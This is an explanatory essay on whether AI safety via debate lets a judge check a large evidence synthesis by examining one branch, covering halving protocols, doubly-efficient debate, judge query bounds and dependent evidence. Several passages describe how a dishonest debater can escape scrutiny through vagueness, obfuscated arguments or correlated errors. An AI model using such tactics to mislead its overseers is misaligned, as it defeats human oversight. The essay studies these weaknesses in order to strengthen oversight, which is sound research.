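# Can a judge check an evidence synthesis by examining one branch of a debate?

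## Debate, evidence synthesis and the question between them

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Developers train the systems to win. If honest argument is the best way to win, this training should produce systems that give true answers.

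An evidence synthesis answers a question by finding, selecting, appraising and weighing many sources. The best-known kind is the systematic review that guides medical treatment, and AI systems now write similar reports on request. Debate seems like a promising way to check these syntheses because the judge has to settle only one contested step. Researchers disagree about whether one step is enough when a conclusion rests on a thousand sources and each proves little alone.

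### The debate game

In a debate, two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. In training, two copies of one model can debate each other, and because human time is scarce, developers can train another model to imitate the judge's decisions. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

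Whether a judge can check a synthesis by examining one branch depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that might hold for only some kinds of question.

"AI safety via debate" uses choosing a holiday as its worked example. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind. Neither debater goes through the beaches, the temperatures and the time of year. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because the switch concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

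The full case for a destination is an argument tree. Its conclusion rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims, down to leaves simple enough for the judge to check directly. A debate follows one branch to one leaf. This report calls that a single-path check. The check is evidence about the branches it skips because Bob, who wants to win, heads for the weakest point he can find in Alice's case. If that point holds, the rest probably does too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The right opening move depends on a vast tree of possible games, but an amateur can learn something about which opening was better from a single game between two strong players.

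The inference depends heavily on the opponent. Beth Barnes, who ran practice debates between people while at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP that a single transcript should not convince a judge, because it supports the answer only on the assumption that the unchallenged points were correct. If Bob is too weak to find the flaw, the judge examines a sound leaf even though the conclusion above it is false.

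### Splitting a question into smaller ones

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand a related proposal, iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested amplification on algorithmic tasks. It relies on recursive decomposition, which means splitting a question into subquestions until someone can answer each one directly. In the holiday example, one helper looks up flight prices, another looks up climates, and a person combines the answers. Developers train a model to imitate the helpers, let the person consult copies of that model on harder questions, train a new model to imitate the person with that assistance, and repeat. Each round adds a layer to the tree of subquestions the model can handle. Amplification builds an answer from all the subquestions, whereas debate inspects only one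 path through the tree, which saves the judge a lot of time if the tree has a thousand leaves. Both methods still need a question that can be split into parts people can answer separately and then recombine.

### How a synthesis gets from sources to a conclusion

A synthesis starts with a search and a selection. It then extracts data from the selected sources, appraises how far to trust them, weighs them together and draws a conclusion. McCreanor, Lum and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing waste in collection of quality-of-life data through better reporting*, give unusually full accounts of the early steps. They wanted to estimate the quality of life of people with coronary artery disease, as measured by a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D. Their search found 5,942 papers. Titles and abstracts were enough to rule out 94% of them, which left 379 to open in full. Of these, 130 had used the questionnaire,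 and only 60 reported the statistics that a meta-analysis needs. (A meta-analysis is a pooled average of study results, usually one that gives the more precise studies more weight.)

The 70 papers excluded at the end covered 133,298 people, more than half of the people in the 130 studies. An argument tree containing only the 60 included papers would have no leaf for any of the excluded papers. For a debater to challenge a bad exclusion, the tree also has to contain the decisions about which papers to exclude.

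Appraisal brings a different difficulty, because trained reviewers often disagree about whether a trial has a low risk of bias. A judge may therefore be unable to settle that claim with a simple check, even though it looks like a leaf of the debate. In *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2*, D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues (2026) describe applying the standard tool for randomised trials to studies of remote therapy for alcohol and drug use. The tool covers five sources of bias: the randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, the measurement of the outcome, and the choice of which result to report. Assessors judge each result separately, so the team made 49 assessments for 34 trials. Trial reports often lacked the information needed to answer the tool's questions, and the team wrote its own guidance on what to assume when this happened. D'Souza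 and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which four people independently applied the tool to 70 trials. Their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

AI research agents follow much the same steps and divide the labour. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines a deep research agent as a system that turns evidence from across the web into a structured report, and identifies reconciling sources as the main difficulty. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the work and creates sub-agents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether to search further. A separate citation agent then matches the report's claims to places in the sources. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes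 a similar system, in which an orchestrator sets tasks, readers extract relevant snippets, an aggregator merges each task's snippets into a mini-report, and a writer produces the final text.

This produces something close to a ready-made argument tree. A debater could challenge a sentence in the report, then the mini-report behind it, then a snippet, and the judge would open one document. The upper part of the tree is less clear because neither design has a separate agent for appraisal or weighing, so those steps happen somewhere within the other agents' work. Anthropic added advice on source quality to its prompts only after human testers noticed that early versions tended to choose content farms over academic papers.

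### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Anthropic reports that running agents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, reducing hours of work to minutes. People take far longer to complete a systematic review. For reviews of animal studies, *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* reports a median of 11.5 months from start to submission, compared with the 6.8 months the reviewers had planned.

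Checking literature reviews has not sped up as much as writing them. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that checking whether an AI-written review is reliable may mean reading the original sources or consulting another expert. This takes time even when the review is sound. Better models can help with checking, but they may also produce more material to check.

A rough calculation shows the scale. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a report rests on 1,000 sources.

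- Deciding whether a paper belongs in a review at all takes a few minutes. McCreanor and colleagues assume 12 full texts an hour for a slow reader and 24 for a fast one. At those rates one person needs 42 to 83 hours just to look at every source.
- Taking the data out properly is much slower. A review of medication use in children, *A transdisciplinary team approach to scoping reviews*, needed more than two hours per study for this. That makes over 2,000 hours, or about a working year.
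- The same review needed about seven hours per included study for the whole project, which would make 7,000 hours.

These rates come from different fields and support only an order-of-magnitude estimate. But a judge spends perhaps two hours reading one source carefully, so a single-path check would take roughly a thousandth of the time needed to go through everything.

Even specialists who spend hours checking a report can misjudge its claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims in AI-written reports on the specialists' own questions in their own fields. A report can contain hundreds of checkable claims, and a hard claim can take hours to check. The finished collection covers 944 claims from 20 reports and took more than 400 expert-hours. The team also hid test claims with known answers among the others, and most of these test claims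 contained a planted error. Working without assistance, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Julian Michael opens the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* with a similar case, a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation that the reader lacks the knowledge to correct. Michael offers debate as a way for the reader to get AI help in judging the report.

### Adding up weak evidence

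The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. It can show how little a single source proves. In an invented example, 60 in 100 small trials of a drug that works report an improvement, as do 50 in 100 small trials of a drug that does nothing. A favourable trial then has a likelihood ratio of 60/50, or 1.2, and an unfavourable trial has a ratio of 40/50, or 0.8. One favourable trial should move someone who began at even odds only slightly, to odds of 1.2 to 1, or a probability of about 55%.

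Likelihood ratios from independent sources multiply, so their logarithms add. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the weight of evidence. Suppose there are a hundred trials, 60 favourable and 40 not. In base-10 logarithms the total weight is

$$60\log_{10}1.2 + 40\log_{10}0.8 \approx 4.75 - 3.88 = 0.87,$$

and even odds become about 7.5 to 1 in favour of the drug. A hundred sources that were nearly worthless one by one have produced a fairly confident conclusion. It is also a delicate one. If five of the 60 favourable trials were really unfavourable, the total falls almost exactly to zero and the odds return to even.

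Adding the weights is valid only if the sources are independent given the claim. This means that once we know whether the drug works, knowing the result of one trial does not help us predict the result of another. Trials that share patients or a faulty instrument break this condition, so adding their weights counts some of the evidence twice.

### The worry in the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues recognized that arguments of this sort fit awkwardly into their game. A debater wins by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, so the judge can examine one path instead of a whole large tree. But among a hundred weak studies, some are bound to be flawed, and exposing one of them shows very little. They suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only when a debater has overstated its strength. In the drug example, Bob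 could win by showing that Alice gave a trial a ratio of 1.2 when it deserved 1.05, but not by showing only that the trial proves little. They add that this needs experiments, because people are often bad at judging probabilistic arguments.

They return to the problem in their list of reasons to worry. Many judgements combine several lines of evidence, while a debate explores only one. They suggest that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, until the dispute narrows to a single consideration. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but they do not know whether it gives the right outcome in general.

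A synthesis would be an easy case for debate if it only added up weights of evidence, but weights add only when the sources are independent and the two sides can argue sensibly about the weight of each. A reviewer who decides that a dozen trials share a defect, or that unfavourable results across a whole literature went unpublished, is not simply adding weights. Barnes described a related problem on AXRP. Some of what a model knows consists of rules of thumb that worked on all the data it has seen, and it is unclear how a judge could check such a rule without going back through the data.

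There are four views on this doubt. Optimists argue that a false summary must contain a false part, and that a capable opponent can lead the judge to it, for instance by halving the set of sources until one remains. Others hold that weak sources cannot be weighed one at a time, because the value of each depends on the others. A third group accepts that the faulty branch exists but doubts that the honest debater can find it with reasonable effort, since a dishonest opponent can build an argument whose error neither side can locate. The fourth view is that debate works for conclusions that survive small errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this view by contrasting a claim supported by two thirds of the published papers with one supported by 50 of 99, where a single bad paper overturns the result.

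## The case that one branch is enough

Optimists argue that weighing evidence is a computation. Whether a reviewer counts a thousand sources, averages their results or multiplies their likelihood ratios, the reviewer follows a procedure that turns sources into a conclusion. If debate lets a judge check any computation by looking at one step, it lets the judge check this one too. On this view, it doesn't matter that each source proves little, because the judge only has to decide whether one step of the procedure went as a debater says it did.

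### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with prime numbers. A judge can quickly test whether any one number is prime, but nobody can test every number up to $2^{100}$, since there are about $10^{30}$ of them. Suppose Alice claims to know how many are prime. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These have to add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after a hundred rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and then test that last number.

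If Alice's total was true, she can give true counts all the way down, and Bob never finds a false half to pick.

### The same protocol for 1,024 studies

The next example uses studies instead of numbers. Alice claims that 612 of 1,024 studies of a drug are favourable, meaning that the treated patients did better than the untreated ones. In fact only 500 are, so most are not favourable. Alice has to commit to one count for the first 512 studies and another for the last 512, and she says 306 for each. The true counts are 262 and 238, so Bob could attack either half, and he picks the last 512. The rest of this invented debate might go as follows.

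| Round | Alice's two counts | True counts | Studies Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306 + 306 | 262 + 238 | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 119 + 187 | 119 + 119 | 769–1,024 |
| 3 | 94 + 93 | 60 + 59 | 769–896 |
| 4 | 47 + 47 | 31 + 29 | 833–896 |
| 5 | 24 + 23 | 14 + 15 | 833–864 |
| 6 | 12 + 12 | 7 + 7 | 833–848 |
| 7 | 6 + 6 | 4 + 3 | 841–848 |
| 8 | 3 + 3 | 2 + 1 | 845–848 |
| 9 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 845–846 |
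| 10 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 846 |

In round 2, Alice tells the truth about one half of the remaining studies, so her claim about the other half must contain the whole lie. After ten rounds, the judge opens study 846, sees that the treated patients did no better, and rules against her. Each round halves the number of studies in dispute, so doubling the literature would add only one round.

The protocol catches tiny errors just as well. If the true count had been 611, ten rounds would have led Bob to the one study that Alice misclassified. But an honest Alice who misclassifies one study in 1,024 can therefore lose a debate about a conclusion that her mistake doesn't affect. She can protect herself by claiming less. If the question is only whether most studies are favourable, she can claim "at least 513" and split that into a minimum for each half. With 612 favourable studies, she can leave out up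 to 99 that she isn't sure of.

Weights of evidence go through the same procedure. In the earlier example of a hundred trials, suppose Alice claims the total of 0.87 but has recorded five unfavourable trials as favourable, so that the true total is almost zero. She states a subtotal for each half of the trials, Bob picks a half with a false subtotal, and after at most seven rounds they reach one trial that Alice has given a weight of +0.08 when it deserves −0.10. The judge reads that trial. (Alice could also have spread her error so thinly that no single weight looks wrong, which is harder to deal with.)

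A simple meta-analysis also comes down to sums. If study $i$ has result $y_i$ and weight $w_i$, the pooled average is

$$\frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i},$$

so Alice states both sums and Bob starts halving whichever one is wrong.

### What the opponent saves

Without Bob, the judge has far more to do. Suppose that exactly 513 of the 1,024 studies are favourable, and that an assistant whom the judge doesn't trust supplies a list of them. If one entry is false, only 512 studies are favourable, which is not a majority. To be certain, the judge has to read all 513, since any unread study might be the false one. At two hours a study, this takes 1,026 hours, compared with two hours with Bob.

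Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, look for protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to a judge without an opponent. They cite a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol works for every computation that draws on a black box like human judgement because, as in the example, the judge has to check every answer if the output depends on all of them being right. But Chen and colleagues show that a judge can manage alone by spot-checking when a small fraction of wrong answers wouldn't change the output. Alice's claim of 612 favourable studies meets this condition. If there is no majority, at least 100 of the 612 must be false, and a judge who reads 17 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding a false one. Bob is most valuable when the evidence is close, because a few wrong answers could then change the result.

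### Procedures that do more than add

A synthesis must also select the studies it adds up, through a search and a series of appraisals, and each step uses the results of earlier ones. Irving and colleagues show that halving also works for this kind of procedure. Alice treats it as a long sequence of steps and describes its state at the midpoint and at the end. If the final state is wrong, there was an error either before or after the midpoint, and Bob says which. Repeating this narrows a procedure of a million steps to a single step in twenty rounds. This version works only for deterministic procedures, in which the same inputs always lead to the same result.

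They also prove a general theorem, DEBATE = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means polynomial: the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.) By a standard result in complexity theory, the answer to any yes-or-no question $q$ of this kind is yes exactly when a chain of alternating conditions holds:

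$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots)$$

The answer is yes exactly when there is some $x_0$ such that for every $x_1$ there is some $x_2$, and so on, for which a quick test $H$ succeeds. This has the form of a debate. Alice, who argues for yes, chooses the values that follow "there is", and Bob chooses those that follow "for every". The judge runs the test once, on the finished exchange. If the answer is yes, Alice can win whatever Bob chooses, and if it is no, Bob can win whatever Alice chooses.

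For comparison, a judge with no help can answer questions in the class P, which can be solved quickly. A judge who checks the work of one AI can answer questions in NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly once found. PSPACE contains both classes and, as far as anyone knows, many other problems, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A synthesis of a thousand papers is a small problem compared with many in PSPACE.

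Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies because they don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also require that the debaters can reveal the evidence and cannot fake it. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody uncovers the coin. In a synthesis, the judge has to be able to open the study at the end of the branch. If the result rests on patient records that nobody will release, the debate may end at a claim the judge cannot check.

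### Making a debater commit

The obvious way for a dishonest debater to escape halving is to be vague. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe running into this problem at OpenAI in late 2019, in practice debates about physics puzzles. They illustrate it with a small debate in which the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The first split produces the claim that five of them are no greater than 10 (there are four), and the next that two lie between 5 and 10. Only 7 does, unless the range includes 5 itself. The dishonest debater wants the range to include 5 when defending this count, and to exclude 5 when defending the claim that the two halves don't overlap.

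A synthesis gives Alice many chances to use the same trick. She might count a study as favourable in one half because its average result was in the right direction, then insist in the other half that "favourable" had always meant statistically significant.

Barnes and colleagues let each debater cross-examine the other. Bob questions copies of Alice from an earlier point in the debate, which haven't seen what came afterwards. If the copies always define "between" the same way, Bob attacks whichever part of the argument that definition makes false. If their answers differ, he shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time. In the idealised setting of complexity theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are too long for the judge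 to read.

Cross-examination works because it makes a debater settle every detail of an argument at the start. Having the debater write all the details down does this more directly.

### One step of a written computation

The theorem DEBATE = PSPACE assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) ask what remains possible when the honest debater has a realistic amount of computing power. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less work than that, even when the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

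The procedure represents human judgement as an oracle, complexity theory's term for a black box that answers questions. The procedure can consult the oracle at any step, for instance on whether a trial has a clear flaw. The debaters fill in these answers by predicting what a person would say, so only the questions that the judge puts to people take human time.

For a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol is very simple.

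1. Alice writes out every step of the procedure, including each predicted human answer, down to her conclusion.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier entries which that step uses.
3. The judge reads the step and those entries, asks a person at most one question, and decides for Bob if the step is wrong and for Alice if it is right.

If every step follows from the entries it uses, the conclusion must be right. So if the conclusion is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow, and Bob can find it by running the procedure himself. If Alice made no mistakes, every step Bob could name will pass.

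The judge checks a step only against the entries that step uses. Suppose Alice wrongly excludes a trial on line 4,000, which makes the pooled average on line 90,000 wrong. Her arithmetic on line 90,000 is still correct given the lines above it, so Bob has to point to line 4,000 and would lose if he pointed to line 90,000.

For a procedure of $T$ steps, each debater does work on the order of $T \log T$. The amount the judge reads grows with the length of a single question to the oracle and with $\log T$, because it takes longer to specify a location in a longer document. The number of questions that people have to answer doesn't grow with $T$.

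### Caffeine and learning

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an evidence synthesis as their own example. A researcher wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and gives the AI a plan in ordinary language:

- Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
- Discard any study with clear methodological flaws.
- Of the rest, keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
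- Pool the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study.
- Use meta-regression to look for reasons why the results differ.

Alice carries out the plan and records the grounds for each step, such as the passage that led her to include a study. Bob searches the record for a mistake. Suppose he objects to her leaving out a study because of a flaw. The judge then asks people only whether the study has the flaw Alice describes, and their answer decides whether she wins or loses the whole debate. In the full version, Alice predicts what share of people will agree with her, since people's answers vary. Nobody checks the search, the other exclusions or the regression, because Bob chose not to object to them.

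*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the same work, compares this with training an AI on meta-analyses without debate. The AI could follow the plan by predicting an expert's answer wherever the plan calls for judgement. But developers would have no reason to trust the result unless experts answered all those questions themselves, which would cost far too much for each training example.

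In another version, the researcher supplies no plan and only asks whether caffeine improves learning. Alice writes the plan, justifies it step by step and carries it out. Bob can then attack the justification too, for instance by disputing that six weeks is long enough. This is closer to how people use AI research agents, since they usually start with just a question.

### Writing everything out, or only one branch

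The judge saves time in this protocol because the debaters do so much work. Alice has to write out the entire review in steps small enough for a person to judge, and Bob has to go through all of them. Recursive debate needs much less writing because Alice spells out only the part that Bob challenges.

The recursive version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse doesn't always save the judge work. Alice states the midpoint of the procedure in every round, and the judge reads each one. When the procedure is a count, the midpoint is a single number. Halfway through a meta-analysis, it might be a table of data from five hundred trials, and the judge would have to read a table like that in each round. With a written record, the judge reads only the disputed line and the entries behind it.

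Recursion is useful when the full record would be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI that reaches its answer through shortcuts that people can't judge directly, but each shortcut can be expanded into many steps that they can judge. Suppose a synthesis uses 1,000 shortcuts and each takes 1,000 steps to justify, so the full record has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice lists the 1,000 shortcuts, Bob picks one, Alice justifies only that one, and Bob picks a step from the justification. She writes 2,000 lines instead of a million. But Bob has to know which shortcut failed before Alice justifies it, and the post describes obfuscated arguments in which neither debater knows.

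Li and colleagues make a similar comparison for argument trees. If every claim splits into $q$ subclaims and the tree is $d$ levels deep, the written-out protocol needs a person to answer only one question. The debaters' work still grows like $q^d$, which they call infeasible in most cases. A review of a thousand sources is probably an exception, because its tree is wide but not very deep, and a team of AI agents can go through a thousand papers twice far more easily than a person can.

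### How many bits the judge must read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's effort by counting the bits the judge reads. They consider a function $f$ that turns $n$ bits into a yes or a no. The bits could be the results of $n$ studies, with 1 for favourable and 0 for unfavourable, and $f$ could give a yes when most of them are 1. Two debaters see all the bits and write a transcript as they argue. The judge reads some bits from the input and the transcript, choosing each one based on those already read, and then gives a verdict. The debate query complexity of $f$, written $DQC(f)$, is the smallest number of bits the judge can read in a debate where the honest side always has a winning strategy. The length of the transcript doesn't count.

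Their first important result concerns functions computed by circuits. If a circuit of $s$ two-input logic gates can compute $f$, then

$$DQC(f) \le \log_2 s + 3.$$

The proof uses a written computation again. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the $\log_2 s$ bits Bob needs to name one gate out of $s$, then reads three more bits for Alice's values of that gate and its two inputs. Everyone knows the circuit, so the judge knows the gate's type and can check whether the three values are consistent.

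For instance, a circuit of 8,192 ($2^{13}$) gates needs only $13 + 3 = 16$ bits. A circuit of that size is large enough for the example of 1,024 studies, because adding up 1,024 yes-or-no results with standard binary adders and checking whether the total exceeds 512 takes a little over 5,000 gates.

The judge can instead follow a single path of wires from the circuit's output down to one input, which means reading at most one more bit than the circuit has layers. This works well for shallow circuits but poorly for long chains of steps. In a circuit with 1,024 layers of 1,024 gates each, following a path may mean reading 1,025 bits, whereas checking one gate of a written computation takes 23.

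No debate can do much better than this. If each of the $n$ studies can affect the answer, $DQC(f)$ is greater than $\log_2 n$. Suppose the judge reads $\ell$ bits. Each bit can send the judge to one of two places next, so over every possible course of the debate there are fewer than $2^\ell$ places where the judge might look. A study in none of those places can never affect the verdict, even in cases where it settles the answer. So $2^\ell$ must exceed $n$. For a majority of 1,024 studies, the judge must therefore read at least 11 bits and never needs more than 16. Choosing at random what to read hardly helps, because a judge who accepts a one-in-three chance of error still needs at least $\log_2 n - 3$ bits.

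The main theorem covers every problem that debate can settle efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : DQC(f) \le O(\log n)\},$$

where PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with the addition of a crib sheet of reasonable length, the same for all questions of a given size. In other words, if a debate can efficiently settle a question at all, some debate can settle it while the judge reads a number of bits that grows only with $\log n$.

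One half of the proof begins with any debate in which the judge needs a long but polynomial time to reach a verdict. After the debate, Alice writes out the judge's reasoning and Bob points to one mistake in it, so the judge has to check only that step. The reasoning has polynomial length, so naming a step takes a multiple of $\log n$ bits. The other half uses the fact that a judge who reads $a \log_2 n$ bits can look at no more than $n^a$ different places. The debaters can therefore leave out rounds that the judge would never look at, and the crib sheet is a table of polynomial size that lists everything the judge might do.

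Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. But 20, which is about $\log_2$ of a million, is only the lower bound, and the guarantee also depends on the size of the circuit. With a billion gates, the judge needs to read 33 bits. This barely weakens the case that one branch is enough, because 33 bits is still very little to read.

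A more serious gap is that a study contains more than one bit of information. At the last step of a real debate, the judge may have to spend two hours on a trial report and then make a difficult decision, but would have to do this only once.

### What the proofs assume

Anyone who doubts that these results carry over to evidence synthesis has to doubt one of the assumptions behind them.

All of the protocols need an opponent who can find the error. When Alice has written everything out, Bob can find it by repeating her work, which takes roughly her computing time and access to the same documents. When AI agents do the synthesis, Bob can often have both. Recursive debate is more demanding because, as Li and colleagues point out, Bob has to know at every level which subclaim is false, and finding it may be much harder than writing the subclaims was for Alice. Barnes and colleagues give a counting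 example in which the honest debater knows that the total is wrong but can't tell which half contains the mistake. Chen and colleagues also question whether the two AIs will have equal abilities and whether one of them will be truthful.

The answers at the leaves must also be correct. The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate. In their 2023 model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is what a person would say. An honest Alice therefore writes down the answer she expects people to give, even when she thinks they are mistaken. At best, the debate gives the conclusion people would have reached by checking everything themselves, including any mistakes they tend to share, such as missing a certain kind of flaw in a trial.

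Alice also has to predict people's answers very accurately. If the judge must answer yes or no, and Alice can only guess the judge's answer on one of the 1,024 appraisals, Bob can steer the debate to that appraisal and win about half the time, however sound the rest of her review is. An ordinary review can tolerate a few doubtful appraisals because they are a small part of the total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that they may overestimate how well AI systems can predict human judgement. In risk-of-bias assessment, where trained reviewers often disagree, there may be no stable answer to predict.

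Finally, the debaters and the judge have to agree on the procedure. Reviewers often publish a protocol before they begin, which helps, but a protocol in ordinary language is much less precise than a circuit. The caffeine plan doesn't specify which databases to search or what makes a flaw "clear". Two reviewers could follow it and reach different conclusions without either taking a step the judge would reject.

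Some requirements are so obvious that nobody writes them down, such as the rule, mentioned by Li and colleagues, that a researcher shouldn't calculate hundreds of subgroup results and then pick the most surprising one to analyse. An AI could break this rule and still produce a record in which every calculation is correct. Adding up weights of evidence has a similar weakness when the sources aren't independent. If forty of the studies drew on the same patients, Alice could record and add every weight correctly, and Bob would have no faulty line to point to even though the total was far too high.

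## The case that weak sources cannot be weighed one at a time

When forty studies cover the same patients, the fortieth deserves almost no weight because it adds little to the other thirty-nine. A judge who reads it alone sees an ordinary trial and gives it as much weight as the first. Holists about evidence think most evidence is like this to some degree. They hold that what a source proves depends on what else the judge knows, so a judge who examines only the source at the end of one branch may have no definite weight to check.

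### How much the tenth paper adds

Probability theory has an exact rule for combining sources that aren't independent. For a claim $H$ and sources $E_1, \ldots, E_n$, the combined likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(E_1,\ldots,E_n\mid H)}{P(E_1,\ldots,E_n\mid \text{not } H)}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(E_i\mid H,\,E_1,\ldots,E_{i-1})}{P(E_i\mid \text{not } H,\,E_1,\ldots,E_{i-1})}.$$

This is the chain rule. Each term is the likelihood ratio of one source given all the sources before it. If the sources are independent, this reduces to multiplying their separate ratios.

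Suppose a judge starts at odds of 1 to 10 on some claim and then reads ten papers. Each paper, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

| Where the ten papers get their data | Combined ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent datasets | 58 | 85% |
| Five datasets, two papers on each | 7.6 | 43% |
| One dataset | 1.5 | 13% |

In the bottom row, the first paper contributes its full factor of 1.5. Anyone who has read it can predict what the other nine will report, whether or not the claim is true, so each of those contributes a factor of 1. The ten papers could look exactly the same in all three rows to someone who reads them separately.

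The order of reading is also arbitrary. If two papers report the same dataset, whichever one the judge reads first gets 1.5 and the other gets 1. The pair has the same combined weight in either order, but there is no fact about how much of it belongs to each paper.

Dependence can also make sources stronger together than apart. Suppose a hospital tosses a coin to decide which of its two wards will get a drug. One document shows that the east ward got it. Another shows that more patients recovered on the east ward than on the west. Neither document alone is evidence about whether the drug works. But if the treated ward has an 80% chance of doing better when the drug works and a 50% chance when it doesn't, the two together have a likelihood ratio of 1.6. A judge who weighed each document alone would give each a likelihood ratio of 1 and miss the evidence they provide together.

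### A bias that two hundred studies share

Once somebody thinks to look, duplicate data is fairly easy to spot. Weak dependence across a large literature is much harder.

Suppose that 200 studies test a drug that is supposed to raise patients' scores on some scale by 0.2. Each study's result typically misses the truth by about 1, so a single study provides almost no evidence. A result of 0.2 has a likelihood ratio of $e^{0.02}$, or about 1.02, in favour of the drug having this effect rather than none. If the 200 results average 0.2 and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is $e^{4}$, or about 55.

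Now suppose that the errors of any two studies have a correlation of $r = 0.05$. The effective number of independent studies is then

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}=\frac{200}{1+199\times 0.05}\approx 18,$$

and the combined likelihood ratio falls from 55 to about 1.4.

A correlation this small could arise if all 200 teams used the same questionnaire and it shifted every result by the same amount, typically about 0.22. In any one study, the random error is about 1, much larger than that shift. Averaging the 200 studies reduces the random error to about 0.07 but leaves the shared shift at about 0.22, which is larger than the drug's supposed effect.

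Two results can't reveal a correlation, so no single pair of studies looks suspicious. Even all 200 results can't reveal a shift that affects them all equally, because it looks just like an effect of the drug. The usual statistical tests for disagreement between studies miss the shift for the same reason, so somebody has to look at how the teams did their work to find it.

Adding more studies of the same kind barely helps. Two thousand of them would be worth 19.8 independent studies, and the most that any number could be worth is $1/r$, or 20. But ten studies that used a different questionnaire, with its own shared error of the same size, would add about 7.

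Alice can therefore weigh each of the 200 studies correctly and still end up far too confident. Whichever study the judge opens will match what she wrote about it.

### Clusters and chains

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends a way of weighing evidence that is hard to check by examining one step. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) contrasts two ways of making decisions, such as choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. Sequence thinking means putting every consideration into a single model and accepting its conclusion. Cluster thinking means considering the question from several perspectives, such as a cost estimate, expert opinion and the track record of similar charities, then weighing their conclusions against each other and limiting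 how much any uncertain perspective can count.

In Karnofsky's example, the sequence thinker halves the vaccination charity's estimated value twice and discounts the space charity's by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%. This leaves a quarter of the first estimate and one 8,000th of the second. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times larger, and an estimate of the value of space colonisation can easily be that large. A cluster thinker wouldn't let that estimate dominate, and would give an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising. The weight of the 200 studies was limited in a similar way, because their shared error kept them from counting as more than 20.

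The single-path check works well for sequence thinking. Karnofsky mentions the economist Robin Hanson's case for signing up for cryonics, which depends on ten propositions, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of them should have had a probability of one in 100,000, the case would fail. Bob would only have to find that proposition, and the judge would only have to examine it. A cluster of perspectives has no single proposition on which the whole conclusion depends.

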